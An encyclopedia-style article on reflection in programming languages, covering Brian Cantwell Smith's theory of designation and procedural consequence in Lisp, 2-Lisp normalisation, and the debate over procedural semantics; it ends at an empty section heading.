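# Self-reference and meaning in computational systems that inspect their own internal states

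## Symbols, interpretations and programs that handle programs

A computer program works on symbols. In a payroll program, some stand for employees and sums of money, and in a chess program, some stand for pieces and squares. A program can also hold symbols that stand for parts of itself, such as its stored instructions, the conclusions it has reached and the step it will take next. In computer science, *reflection* is a program's ability to inspect such descriptions of itself and act on them. The study of reflection draws on logic, programming language design and the philosophy of language. Much of its vocabulary comes from Brian Cantwell Smith's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982).

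Smith held that explaining a symbol inside a machine requires two separate descriptions, one of what the symbol stands for and one of what the machine does with it. In most programs the two are so closely linked that nobody needs to separate them. The difference matters when the symbols stand for the machine's own workings. It raises the questions of what determines a symbol's meaning if its effects on the machine do not, and what happens when a symbol refers to the reasoner itself.

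### Numerals, numbers and the names of words

The number eight is even and is the cube of two, while the numeral 8 is a written mark with two loops. Roman writers wrote the same number as VIII, and in binary it is 1000. Treating numerals and numbers as the same thing is usually harmless, but it causes confusion about how many digits eight has, because only numerals have digits. The decimal numeral has one and the binary numeral has four. The same confusion can arise when a computer lists a file named "10" ahead of a file named "9". The sorting program compares the numerals character by character, and the character 1 comes before the character 9, although ten is the larger number.

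Philosophers draw a similar distinction for language in general, between the *use* of an expression and the *mention* of it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005), someone who writes "Jim went to Paris" uses the name to talk about a man, while someone who writes "'Jim' has three letters" mentions the name, and the inner quotation marks signal that the subject is the word itself. Writers often omit these marks. A Simon Fraser University page on the distinction, *use and mention*, quotes John Stuart Mill's "Virtuous, for example, is the name of a class". Mill was calling the word "virtuous" a name, since being virtuous is a quality of people and names nothing.

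Quotation also blocks the substitution of synonyms, which almost everywhere else keeps a true sentence true. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same, but "'Bachelor' has eight letters" is true and "'Unmarried man' has eight letters" is false. Similarly, if a mathematician puts x in quotation marks, the result names the twenty-fourth letter of the alphabet, and the letter no longer stands for an unspecified number.

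Philosophers still disagree about how quotation does this. On one old account, which Willard Van Orman Quine and Alfred Tarski both described, a quotation is a single unstructured name, so "Cicero" occurs inside its own quotation only in the way that "cat" occurs inside "cattle". This explains why swapping in another name for Cicero fails. Donald Davidson objected that the account gives readers no rule for understanding the quotation of a symbol they have never seen before, although they plainly can understand it. The designer of a programming language has an easier task, because they can specify the rule.

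### Interpretation, proof and truth

Logicians study symbols apart from their meanings, then assign meanings to them in a controlled way. They call such an assignment an *interpretation*. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Smith writes it as a function Φ from symbols to the things they stand for.

Take a small language with numerals, the sign + and the sign =. An interpretation first gives each simple sign a meaning, so that Φ("2") is the number two, Φ("3") is the number three and Φ("+") is the operation of addition. A further rule covers compounds:

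Φ("a + b") = the result of applying the operation Φ("+") to Φ("a") and Φ("b")

This rule makes "2 + 3" stand for five. It also applies to compounds of compounds, such as "(2 + 3) + 3", so a few clauses determine the meaning of infinitely many expressions. Logicians call such an interpretation *compositional* because the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Quotation needs its own clause because what the quotation of "bachelor" stands for does not depend on the meaning of "bachelor".

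A sentence is true or false only under an interpretation of its symbols. The sign +, for example, need not mean addition. A second interpretation could keep the meanings of the numerals but assign multiplication to +. Then "2 + 3" stands for six, and the sentence "2 + 3 = 5", which is true under the first interpretation, is false.

A *proof* in a formal system does not depend on an interpretation of the symbols. It is a list of lines in which each line is an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule, and the rules refer only to the shapes of the lines. Suppose one rule is "from a line of the form a + b = c, write the line b + a = c". Anyone can apply it, or check that someone else has applied it, without knowing what + stands for. The interpretation does not change the derivation, but it can change whether the lines are true. If + stands for addition, the rule never leads from a true line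 to a false one. If + stands for subtraction, the rule leads from "5 + 3 = 2", which is true, to "3 + 5 = 2", which is false.

A set of rules does not automatically suit an interpretation, so showing that it does takes an argument. A system is *sound* if everything its rules derive from true premises is also true. It is *complete* if its rules can derive everything that must be true whenever the premises are. Both properties connect symbol manipulation with meaning.

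### Lisp

Most early work on reflection used the programming language Lisp (short for "list processor"), which John McCarthy and his group at MIT developed for the IBM 704 computer. In *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine, Part I*, McCarthy (1960) explained that they designed it for a planned system called the Advice Taker. Users would give the system commands and statements of fact, and it would draw conclusions from them and show "common sense" in carrying out its instructions. Such a program has to handle sentences as data, as well as numbers.

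The data of Lisp are symbols, numerals and lists. A list may contain other lists, so (A B (C D)) has three elements, the last of which is a list. CAR returns the first element of a list, CDR returns the list without its first element, and CONS adds an element to the front. A function application is also written as a list, with the function first and its arguments after it, so (+ 2 3) is a call to add two and three.

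McCarthy began with two notations. He wrote functions in lowercase letters with square brackets, as in car[x], and data in capitals with parentheses. He then gave rules for translating every function into data, so that Lisp functions could work on Lisp functions. Under these rules car[x] becomes the list (CAR X), written here in the modern style without commas. After translation, a list could be either an instruction to carry out or simply data. McCarthy distinguished the two with his first rule, which translates a piece of data E as (QUOTE E).

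A procedure called EVAL processes the stored text. It returns a numeral unchanged, the current value of a variable, and, for (QUOTE E), E itself without processing it. For a list that begins with an ordinary function, EVAL processes the arguments in order and then applies the function to the results. McCarthy paired EVAL with a function called *apply*, which takes the text of any Lisp function and its arguments and computes the result. In theory, he wrote, *apply* acts as a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other, and in practice it runs programs.

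One short expression is enough to show that program and data share a form:

| Expression | What Lisp returns |
|---|---|
| `(+ 2 3)` | `5` |
| `(QUOTE (+ 2 3))` | `(+ 2 3)` |
| `(CAR (QUOTE (+ 2 3)))` | `+` |
| `(CONS (QUOTE *) (CDR (QUOTE (+ 2 3))))` | `(* 2 3)` |
| `(EVAL (CONS (QUOTE *) (CDR (QUOTE (+ 2 3)))))` | `6` |

In the top row, Lisp runs (+ 2 3) as a program. In the next two rows, the same text is a list with three elements. In the fourth, Lisp builds a new program from the list's elements, with * (multiplication) in place of +, and in the last row EVAL runs it.

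It is easy to confuse use and mention here, as McCarthy himself did. A correction to his memo of March 1959, *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine*, reports a conceptual error in the first definition of EVAL. To call a function, that version of EVAL substituted the argument for the variable throughout the function's text, even inside quotations. For example, given the argument 5, a function of X with the text (CONS X (QUOTE X)) should return 5 paired with the symbol X. Substituting everywhere turns the text into (CONS 5 (QUOTE 5)), which returns 5 paired with 5. McCarthy fixed this with a new substitution procedure that leaves everything after a QUOTE unchanged. Philosophers had encountered the same problem when they tried to put variables inside quotation marks.

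Smith found a subtler confusion, between numerals and numbers, in all the Lisps of his day. Programmers abbreviate (QUOTE 2) to '2. By the ordinary meaning of quotation, '2 stands for the numeral, so (+ 1 '2) is a call to add one to a written mark, which makes no more sense than adding one to the name "Jim". Those Lisps all returned 3, because EVAL returns the numeral 2 for both 2 and '2, and addition therefore receives the same input either way. This does no damage in everyday programming, but losing track of which symbols stand for things and which stand for symbols is a serious problem in a program whose subject is its own expressions.

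Smith called an element inside the machine, such as a stored numeral, a list or a piece of program, a *structure*. A structure differs both from the characters on a programmer's screen and from whatever it stands for. When a Lisp program replaces the first element of a list, a structure changes inside the machine, but the text the programmer typed does not. The *processor* is the active part of the system, which reads structures and acts on them. Programmers usually call it the interpreter, a name Smith thought almost a great joke. It does not supply an interpretation in the logician's sense, which is an assignment of meanings to symbols. It turns (+ 2 3) into 5 by responding only to the form of the structures, and it would operate in the same way if nobody had ever taken 2 to stand for two.

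### Where the subject came from

Ancient Greek philosophers knew versions of the puzzle posed by "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. In the twentieth century, logicians began to treat such self-reference mathematically. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 how to construct a sentence of arithmetic that is true exactly when it has no proof in a given formal system. Davidson (1979) recounts that Tarski, while working on the definition of truth, looked for a proper theory of quotation marks and concluded that the attempt led immediately to absurdity and contradiction. Tarski's solution was a hierarchy of languages, in which the truth of sentences in one language can be discussed only in a richer language above it.

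Artificial intelligence researchers came to self-reference for practical reasons. According to Smith, the first general problem solvers had little information about any one field and searched aimlessly. Researchers then wrote procedures for narrow tasks, which worked for those tasks but could not be used for others. The next systems stored explicit statements about their field and reasoned from them. This made their knowledge flexible, but their way of reasoning was still rigid, so by the late 1970s many researchers wanted to give programs explicit statements about how to reason, too.

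In *Reflexive Interpreters*, a thesis proposal at MIT, Jon Doyle (1978) wanted to build problem solvers that hold a model of themselves and can examine their current goals and past actions. Under one of his sample rules, a program facing more than five options should reorganise its store of facts to filter them better. The rule concerns the program's state rather than which option to take, so a program can follow it only if it has some description of that state. Doyle also argued against copying Tarski's hierarchy, in which each level has its own language. Sentences had to be objects that other sentences could mention, but separate languages might put knowledge at one level out of reach at another. Useful advice often refers to both the outside problem and the state of the program solving it, so he preferred a single language for both.

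Smith called the assumption behind such projects the knowledge representation hypothesis. This is the view that any intelligent mechanism contains parts that outside observers naturally read as statements of what it knows, and that these parts help cause its behaviour through their form alone, regardless of what observers take them to mean. The reflection hypothesis, which extends this view, is that if a program can reason about the world by manipulating representations of it, the program can reason about itself by manipulating representations of its own operations and structures. Smith adopted both as working assumptions without believing them. He saw no reason to accept that all knowing works by representation, and he doubted even that a machine built that way could know anything. He also warned against treating representation and reflection as one idea, because a program may consist entirely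 of representations and have no access to any of them.

Smith's interest began in June 1976, when, as a student spending the summer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, he set out to learn KRL, a knowledge representation language by Daniel Bobrow and Terry Winograd, by describing KRL in KRL. He expected to learn quickly because he would have "both to use and to mention" the language. He eventually gave the project up, but by then it had helped KRL's designers. In 1977 Bobrow and Winograd wrote that Smith had completed a brief sketch, that the work on it had shown how inconsistent and irregular the language was, and that much of the next version, KRL-1, grew from it (quoted in Henry Thompson's 2024 draft foreword to Smith's *Computational Reflections*).

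*Levels of Representation* (1979), a working document for KRL-1, separates several meanings of the word "unit". The word had referred to a string of characters, a Lisp record and a chunk of memory, so the team added subscripts to distinguish them. They put the entity that a unit stood for on a separate level. The document also anticipates a complete description of KRL-1 in KRL-1, which the processor could use to guide its work. According to Thompson, nobody finished KRL-1.

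Smith still wanted a description that takes part in running the system. He spent most of the next five years on his own language, MANTIQ, then in February 1981 narrowed the problem to Lisp and had a working reflective dialect, 3-Lisp, within a few weeks. Explaining in plain English why he had built it that way took the rest of the year and about ten times the effort of the programming. He thought one reason was that the code of 3-Lisp specified what the machine would do with each structure, but the theory of what those structures stood for, on which the whole design depended, had not at first been written down anywhere.

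## What a symbol stands for and what it makes the machine do

Smith's theory relates the notation that people type and read, the structures inside the machine, and everything those structures can stand for, including other structures. Smith suggested that the human equivalents are language, mind and world.

He gave the relations between them Greek letters:

- Θ (theta) leads from a piece of notation to the structure it produces inside the machine.
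- Φ (phi) leads from a structure to what it designates, which he also called its *declarative import*.
- Ψ (psi) leads from a structure to what the processor does with it, including the structure it returns. This is its *procedural consequence*.

Φ connects symbols with the world, and Ψ connects symbols with other symbols inside one head or one machine. The letters are therefore meant to suggest philosophy and psychology, respectively.

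Smith illustrates the scheme with a conversation, supposing that people store English sentences in an internal mental language. One person says "a composer who died in 1750" and another replies "J. S. Bach". Θ maps the phrase to a structure in the listener's mind, Ψ maps that structure to a second one, and the inverse of Θ turns the second one into the spoken name. Φ maps both mental structures to the same man, so Ψ preserves designation here. In a different case, someone hears "the pseudonym of Samuel Clemens" and replies "Mark Twain", which is the name that the phrase designates. Lisp mixes these two ways of answering.

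A session at a Lisp terminal follows the same route:

what Lisp prints = Θ⁻¹(Ψ(Θ(what the user types)))

Φ does not appear in this formula. A user who asks for the square root of 2 types one expression and gets back another, such as 1.414, and no number passes between user and machine. The record of a session therefore can't provide the evidence for Φ, so Smith took it from programmers. Anyone learning Lisp has to learn that its numerals stand for numbers and that T and NIL stand for truth and falsity. Programmers also use Lisp terms to refer to things in English, as in "the CAR of that list is the atom LAMBDA" (an atom is a Lisp symbol). Smith called this an empirical claim about the minds of programmers, which no existing theory or implementation could settle.

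On his view, the designations also explain the behaviour. Lisp returns 5 for (+ 2 3) because its designers already took the expression to stand for five and built the processor accordingly. If the processor had returned another number, it would have been wrong, and the expression would still have stood for five. The distinction between Φ and Ψ is useful even to someone who doubts that anything besides behaviour can fix what an expression stands for.

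A proof that a logical system is sound is informative because logicians define truth and proof separately. Smith wanted to be able to ask a similar question about a programming language, Lisp, which is whether its processor treats symbols in a way that suits their meanings. Asking this requires an account of the meanings that is separate from the processor. A proof that a program sorts its input, or that one implementation of Lisp matches another, does not answer the question.

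### Why Φ and Ψ need a joint function

For arithmetic without variables, separate rules for Φ and Ψ are enough. Programs that change the machine's state cause trouble, as in an expression from the 1984 paper:

(+ 1 (PROG (SETQ A 2) A))

PROG here runs its steps in order and returns the result of the last one. SETQ gives a variable a new binding, the structure the processor finds when it looks up the variable. Suppose A's binding is initially 7.

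| Part, in order of processing | Designates (Φ) | Returns (Ψ) | Binding of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | the number one | `1` | `7` |
| `(SETQ A 2)` | not needed here | not needed here | `2` |
| `A` | the number two | `2` | `2` |
| the whole expression | the number three | `3` | `2` |

A full account of the expression must include three facts: it designates the number three, it returns the numeral 3, and it gives A a new binding. A rule for Φ that ignored processing would use A's value in the original state, which is 7, and so give eight as the number the whole expression designates.

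Smith ran into this problem. His thesis first defines Φ and Ψ separately. It then gives an example in which a program starts with the list (2 3), replaces the first element with 5, and adds one to the first element. The program plainly designates six, but his equations gave three because they used the list as it was before the replacement. He considered banning such changes from the language, or not assigning designations to expressions that make them. He rejected both options and defined a joint function, Σ (sigma), which he called the full significance of a structure.

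Σ takes a structure together with its context. The context includes the *environment*, which records the bindings of variables, and the *field*, which contains all the structures in the machine and the links between them. It also includes the *continuation*, which is the rest of the computation that is waiting for a result. In outline:

Σ: structure, environment, field, continuation → structure returned, thing designated, new environment, new field

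Φ and Ψ are then two components of what Σ produces. The *3-LISP Reference Manual* (Smith and des Rivières, 1983), a working draft for the reflective dialect, defines them this way.

The two relations remain distinct even though a single function, Σ, covers both. Processing an early part of an expression can change what a later part designates, but the fact that a structure designates something changes nothing in the machine. The two calculations also stay separate inside Σ. A theorist finds what (+ 2 3) designates by applying the addition function to the numbers two and three, and finds what it returns by following the processor's handling of the structures. This careful treatment makes proofs long. In the thesis, showing that (CAR '(A B C)) both designates and returns the atom A, with no side effects, takes about 25 numbered steps.

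### The contrast with denotational and operational semantics

Computer scientists have two standard ways to give the meaning of a program. *Operational semantics* describes the steps a machine takes when it runs the program. *Denotational semantics* assigns the program a mathematical object, built up from the objects assigned to its parts. For a program that changes memory, the object might be a function from each possible machine state to the resulting state. People sometimes treat these as two accounts of the same relation.

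Smith insisted that Φ, what a symbol designates, and Ψ, what the machine does with it, are different relations, so an account of one cannot replace an account of the other. The numeral 5, for example, designates a number but returns a numeral. Φ and Ψ therefore do not correspond to denotational and operational semantics, the two standard styles. A theorist could describe Ψ operationally, by listing the processor's steps, or denotationally, as a function from structures and contexts to structures and contexts, but either description would be an account of what the machine does.

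The thesis illustrates the difference with a machine that can store only integers of limited size and returns a negative numeral when it adds eighteen million to nineteen million. An accurate denotational account of the usual kind has to predict this result, so it makes + denote a modified addition function that gives a negative number for these two arguments. On that account, the machine returned what the expression denotes. For Smith, + designates ordinary addition and the expression designates thirty-seven million, so under his theory the machine returned a numeral for the wrong number.

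He accepted the mathematics of denotational semantics and borrowed continuations from it to define Σ. He also granted that this tradition, unlike purely operational accounts, deals with real numbers and functions outside the machine. He objected to how theorists handle programs that jump or alter memory, and quoted a textbook's conclusion that such features call for "more complicated denotations". He thought that once the numeral 5 denotes a function over machine states and the rest of the computation, "denotation" no longer means standing for something in the ordinary sense.

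Σ includes the numeral the machine returns, so it does not hide overflow. This matters because, as a defender of the standard approach could fairly point out, programmers need to know about overflow, and a semantics that hid it would be dangerous. Part of the dispute is therefore about terminology, but the theories also differ in what they can express. With only an account of behaviour, we can say that the overflowing machine differs from a specification or from another machine, but not that its answer is wrong for the sum it was given.

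The framework also leaves open whether to treat a program as a text that describes a computation from outside, as a specification does, or as a structure inside the machine that helps bring the computation about. The computation belongs under Φ on the first view, because the program designates it, and under Ψ on the second. Smith thought the second view suited Lisp better, but he was not sure that anyone could reconcile the two.

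### The law of Lisp evaluation

With Φ and Ψ both in hand, Smith could ask how they are related in existing Lisps. EVAL seemed to obey a law with two cases. Leaving context aside, and with S as the set of all structures in the machine, it reads:

For every structure s:
if Φ(s) is in S, then Ψ(s) = Φ(s);
otherwise, Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s).

Lisp returns the thing an expression stands for if that thing is inside the machine. If it is outside, Lisp returns another structure that stands for the same thing.

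| Lisp expression | What it designates | Is that a structure? | What Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(+ 1 2)` | the number three | no | `3`, a numeral for it |
| `T` | truth | no | `T` |
| `'3` | the numeral 3 | yes | `3`, the numeral itself |
| `(CAR '(A B C))` | the atom A | yes | `A`, the atom itself |

Returning the thing a symbol designates is called *de-referencing*. Lisp de-references when it can and simplifies when it can't, since no machine can return an actual number or truth value. The same operation therefore produces both the Bach reply and the Mark Twain reply.

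This makes the result of evaluation ambiguous. In the table, (+ 1 2) and '3 both return the numeral 3, but the first designates a number and the second a numeral. Someone who knows only that X evaluates to 3 cannot tell which of these X designates. The law does not help, because applying it requires knowing whether X designates a structure, and Smith pointed out that no general procedure can decide that.

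The law also explains why older Lisps returned 3 for (+ 1 '2). EVAL de-references '2 but only simplifies 1, yet addition receives a numeral in both cases, and nothing in the numerals shows which operation produced them.

Lisp's equality test provides a counterexample to the law itself. The expression (EQ 3 '3) should designate falsity, because the number three and the numeral 3 are different things. Lisp returns T, because both arguments evaluate to the same numeral. T designates truth, so the result and the expression designate different things. Redefining EQ to test whether its arguments *evaluate* to the same thing would save the law. But every other ordinary procedure would need the same treatment, and the designations of the arguments would then no longer help determine what the whole expression designates. Smith wrote out the new definition of EQ and rejected it because he thought it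 better to change Lisp than the meaning of "equal".

The thesis calls the law the evaluation theorem but only outlines a proof, which would first check each primitive procedure and then extend the result to every procedure built from them. EQ, on its natural reading, fails that check. The law is best taken as an accurate description of how Lisp handles expressions that keep numbers and numerals apart, with exceptions where a program mixes them.

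Smith also objected to the word "evaluate". In mathematics, the value of an expression is what it designates. If x is 2 and y is 3, the value of x + y is the number five, whether one uses Arabic or Roman numerals. In that sense no computer can evaluate (+ 2 3), since the value is a number and a computer can return only a structure. One way to avoid this problem is to declare that numerals designate themselves. Smith accepted that this works mathematically but thought it was false. Addition is an operation on numbers, so if 2 and 3 designated only themselves, (+ 2 3) would have nothing to do with addition.

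He suspected that the confusion began with QUOTE. In the lambda calculus, a notation for functions that influenced Lisp, expressions designate functions and not other expressions, so its rules can never return what an expression designates. Quotation let Lisp expressions designate Lisp's own structures, and EVAL returned those structures whenever an expression designated them.

### Normalisation

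Smith replaced the two cases with a single requirement:

For every structure s: Φ(Ψ(s)) = Φ(s), and Ψ(s) is in normal form.

Processing an expression must always preserve what it designates, whether that is a number or another expression. The result must also be in normal form, because a processor that returned every structure unchanged would preserve designation but never compute anything. Brian Cantwell Smith called this operation *normalisation*.

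The lambda calculus has a notion of normal form already. In that notation λx.x is the function that returns its argument, and computing means substituting arguments for variables. One of the thesis's examples runs as follows:

[λz.((λy.(λz.yz)) z)] (λg.g)
[λz.((λy.(λw.yw)) z)] (λg.g)
[λz.(λw.zw)] (λg.g)
λw.(λg.g)w
λw.w

The first step only renames a variable, and the others each make a substitution. Every line designates the same function, and the last is in normal form because no further substitution is possible. Smith could not adopt this definition. If a normal form is whatever the processor can take no further, then the statement that the processor produces normal forms is circular. He set three conditions instead, which the thesis also writes out formally:

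- A normal form is *context-independent*. Its designation and its result are the same in every environment and every field.
- It is *free of side effects*. Processing it changes neither the environment nor anything else in the machine or outside it.
- It is *stable*. In every context, processing returns the structure itself, so that Ψ(s) = s.

The numeral 2 meets all three conditions because it designates the same number in every context, has no side effects, and returns itself when evaluated. A variable fails the first condition because its designation depends on its binding. An expression that prints "hello" and then returns 2 fails the second because printing is a side effect. The expression (+ 1 1) is not stable because it returns 2 rather than itself.

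Two of these conditions mention processing, so some of the circularity seems to remain. The thesis removes it by also requiring that the kind of thing designated determine the kind of structure returned. A number must yield a numeral, a truth value one of two constants, and a function a structure called a closure. A designer can draw up this list before writing any processor, but must then prove that the finished processor follows it and that the listed structures meet the three conditions.

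Normal forms are stable, so normalising twice gives the same result as normalising once. Evaluation doesn't have this property. In an ordinary Lisp, evaluating '(+ 2 3) returns the list (+ 2 3), and evaluating that list returns 5. A programmer who loses count of how many times a structure has been evaluated can end up with a different answer.

### 2-Lisp

Smith built 2-Lisp, a complete programming language, to meet this requirement and to serve as the basis for the reflective dialect, 3-Lisp. He kept side effects and other features that theorists often avoid, partly to show that a language with these features can have a tidy semantics.

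In 2-Lisp, numerals designate numbers, and the constants $T and $F designate truth and falsity. Lists in square brackets, called *rails*, designate sequences. Expressions in parentheses apply a function to its arguments. Quotation has its own kind of structure, the *handle*, written with a leading quote mark, so 'X is the handle of the atom X. Every structure has exactly one handle, whereas in older Lisps a quotation was an ordinary list beginning with QUOTE, and the machine could hold several quotations of the same structure. Handles have handles too, so ''X designates 'X.

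Programmers usually explain QUOTE as an instruction to defer evaluation. In Smith's view, that describes what the processor does with a quotation but omits that the quotation is a name. A handle in 2-Lisp is already a normal-form name for a structure, so the processor returns it unchanged.

| 2-Lisp expression | What it designates | What 2-Lisp returns |
|---|---|---|
| `(+ 2 3)` | the number five | `5` |
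| `'(+ 2 3)` | the expression (+ 2 3) | `'(+ 2 3)` |
| `(CAR '(A . B))` | the atom A | `'A` |
| `↑(+ 2 3)` | the numeral 5 | `'5` |
| `↓'2` | the number two | `2` |

For (+ 2 3), 2-Lisp returns the same answer as any other Lisp. The second expression designates a structure. An older Lisp would strip off the quote mark and return the structure, but 2-Lisp returns the handle. The dot in the third expression separates the two halves of a pair, whose first half is the atom A. An older Lisp would return A, but 2-Lisp returns a name for A. In each of these rows, the result designates the same thing as the expression.

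Normalisation therefore never adds or removes a quote mark by itself, so a programmer who wants to move between a thing and its name has to write an arrow. The up arrow, ↑, names the structure its argument normalises to, whereas a quote mark names the expression as written. So '(+ 2 3) names the unevaluated sum, and ↑(+ 2 3) names the numeral 5. The down arrow, ↓, goes from a name to the thing it names. In ↓'2, the handle '2 designates the numeral 2, which designates the number two, so the whole expression designates the number. This works only if the named structure, here the numeral 2, is in normal form. The expression ↓↑s always has the same designation and the same result as s.

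Confusing a numeral with a number, which earlier Lisps allowed, causes an error in 2-Lisp. In (+ 1 '2), the argument '2 stays '2, which designates a numeral, and addition works only on numbers. 2-Lisp also has separate tests for the two: (NUMBER 3) and (NUMERAL '3) both return $T, while (NUMBER '3) returns $F.

Equality becomes simpler too. Older Lisps had two tests, EQ and EQUAL, and beginners had to memorise when two lists counted as the same. 2-Lisp has one:

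(= [1 2 3] [1 2 3]) returns $T
(= '[1 2 3] '[1 2 3]) returns $F

The first line compares a sequence of numbers with itself. The second compares two rails, which look alike but are separate objects in the machine. Both lines use the same test, and the quote marks determine what it compares.

A 2-Lisp program can also refer to the processor's own work, through a procedure called NORMALISE. The expression (NORMALISE '(+ 2 3)) designates the structure that (+ 2 3) normalises to, which is the numeral 5, so it returns '5, a handle that names that numeral. In Smith's symbols, NORMALISE designates the function Ψ, or Φ(NORMALISE) = Ψ. The handle distinguishes this result from that of (+ 2 3), which returns the numeral 5 itself.

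### Closures and the functions they designate

Functions are the hardest case for normal form. A function on the numbers pairs each of infinitely many numbers with a result, so a machine cannot store all the pairs. It must instead store a finite structure that designates the function. Smith used the *closure*, which Lisp programmers already knew.

In 2-Lisp, LAMBDA forms a name for a function, and the doubling function can be written like this:

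(LAMBDA SIMPLE [X] (+ X X))

SIMPLE marks an ordinary procedure, [X] lists the variables, and (+ X X) is the body. When 2-Lisp normalises this expression, it returns a closure containing the variables, the body and the environment in which the programmer defined the function. The stored environment makes the closure context-independent. If the body also contained another variable, N, the closure would keep the binding that N had at the point of definition, so it would designate the same function wherever the program later used it.

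Many discussions of Lisp leave it unclear whether a closure is a function or a piece of text. On Smith's account, it is a structure that designates a function. Suppose the name DOUBLE is bound to the closure above. Then DOUBLE designates a function, and a function has no body or list of variables, so (BODY DOUBLE) is an error. ↑DOUBLE designates the closure, which has a body, and (BODY ↑DOUBLE) designates the expression (+ X X).

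A closure is a normal-form name for a function, and one function can have several. For example, someone could also define doubling as (LAMBDA SIMPLE [X] (* 2 X)). The two definitions designate the same function, because they pair every number with the same result, but their bodies differ, so they produce different closures. Each number, truth value and structure has only one normal-form name in 2-Lisp. Smith could not arrange this for functions, because the processor would have to recognise whenever two definitions designate the same function, and no algorithm can do that in general. If he had insisted on unique names, some expressions that designate functions would have had no normal form. For the same reason, = works on everything in 2-Lisp except functions.

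A program can still compare two closures, but Smith and des Rivières point out that closures are distinguished much more finely than functions, so two different closures can represent the same function. A closure keeps the whole definition and its environment because Smith and des Rivières have no theory of which details matter to a procedure and which are accidents of how someone wrote it. In 1984, Smith called closures failures in the sense that they store much more than anyone should need to identify a procedure, and he could not say what to leave out.

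## Whether behaviour alone can fix meaning

In the 1970s, several psychologists and computer scientists made nearly the opposite assumption to Smith's, that the meaning of a sentence is a procedure for a mind or a machine to carry out. This theory, *procedural semantics*, gives little reason to treat Φ as separate from Ψ. If it is right, a full account of what a symbol makes a system do also explains what the symbol means.

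### Meaning as a procedure

The idea came from systems that answered questions in English. Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat (1995), in *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics*, trace it to William Woods, who introduced it to computational linguistics in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and it became the basis of several interfaces to databases. Such an interface might turn "Which flights from Boston arrive before noon?" into a small program:

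`for every x in FLIGHTS: if ORIGIN(x) = BOSTON and ARRIVAL(x) < 12:00, print x`

The system answers the question by running the program.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to human understanding in *Procedural Semantics* (1977). He compared understanding a sentence to the way a computer first compiles a program, translating the programmer's text into instructions the machine can carry out, and then executes those instructions. On this analogy, a listener compiles a sentence into a mental program, which is the sentence's meaning, and may or may not run it. Someone can therefore understand "Close the window" and leave the window open.

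In *Procedural semantics as a theory of meaning*, Woods (1981) identified meaning with an abstract procedure for determining whether a sentence is true or what a phrase refers to. Such a procedure may be impossible to finish. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A procedure that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on will run forever unless it reaches a counterexample, but it still specifies exactly what would make the conjecture false.

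An awkward result of identifying meanings with procedures is that two pupils can apply "even" to the same numbers and mean different things by it, because one looks at the last digit and the other divides by two and looks for a remainder. Patrick Suppes's *Procedural Semantics*, from a 1979 symposium, acknowledges that one computable function ordinarily has an unbounded number of procedures that compute it. A supporter of the theory can answer that the difference between the pupils is real, since the first pupil's method fails in base five, where 11 stands for six.

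The database systems had another weakness as a theory of meaning. According to Fernandes and colleagues, nobody had given Woods's procedural notation a completely precise semantics, and the published accounts depended heavily on its Lisp implementation. If an account explains English by translating it into Lisp, the explanation is unclear wherever the meaning of Lisp is unclear, and Smith had found many such problems in Lisp.

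### Fodor's two programs

The philosopher Jerry Fodor attacked the theory in *Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother* (1978). Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, describes the paper's target as artificial intelligence in general and procedural semantics in particular. Fodor's main example, based on a suggestion by Georges Rey, is retold by Rapaport (2015) in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*. One computer simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess, and the two machines go through the same internal steps. For instance, when each machine copies one memory cell over another, a bishop has taken a pawn in the chess program and a brigade has overrun an outpost in the war program.

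The argument can take the following form:

1. A theory of meaning has to explain how language relates to the world.
2. Procedural semantics identifies the meaning of a sentence with the program it compiles into.
3. Programs on different subjects can compile into the same instructions and run in the same way.
4. The compiled program and its run therefore do not determine what the original sentences were about.
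5. Procedural semantics could make the connection by adding tests, such as a routine that uses a camera to check whether an object is a bishop.
6. It would then be a form of *verificationism*, the view that the meaning of a sentence is the method of checking whether it is true, and that view is highly implausible.

The usual objections to verificationism show why Fodor could treat this last step as damaging. People understand the claim that it rained on the site of Rome on a certain day five thousand years ago, though they cannot check it. A laboratory can also adopt a new test for lead without changing what "lead" means.

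Few real programs match as exactly as Fodor's pair. One of Rapaport's examples is a method for analysing X-ray diffraction data that also solves Sudoku puzzles, but only after a few modifications. The argument needs only the possibility of a match, though, and a smaller example that Rapaport takes from Michael Rescorla is easy to check. A program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b, until the second number is 0. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it proceeds like this:

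(115, 20) → (20, 15) → (15, 5) → (5, 0)

Given 115 and 20, a machine whose users write numbers in base ten prints 5, which is the correct greatest common divisor. Suppose a second machine handles the digits in the same way, but its users write numbers in base thirteen. For them, 115 stands for 169 + 13 + 5, or 187 in base ten, and 20 stands for 26. The greatest common divisor of those numbers is 1, so 5 is the wrong answer. Rescorla concludes that only the first machine executes the program for greatest common divisors.

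Johnson-Laird replied to Fodor in the same issue of *Cognition* with *What's Wrong With Grandma's Guide to Procedural Semantics*, and Fodor responded with *In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird* (1979). One way to defend the procedural view is to argue, as *The mind as a computational system* (2017) does, that a sentence can have meaning even though its machine-language translation has none. The paper holds that an expression in a higher-level language, such as (city Boise), has the same relation to the world as a sentence of logic or English. Training creates that relation when someone learns the language. This answers the charge that programs can't be about anything, but it also means that the run of the program alone no longer supplies the meaning, because the training took place outside it.

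A defender of Woods's version can instead deny that the meaning of a sentence is the compiled program. On this view, the meaning is an abstract procedure, which can include the step "find out whether the bishop is on this square", and no check on brigades would count as carrying out that step. The war and chess programs would then express different procedures even though they run identically. But describing the step already uses the word "bishop" with its ordinary meaning, so the theory assumes the relation between words and things that it was supposed to explain.

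### What it takes for a processor to be wrong

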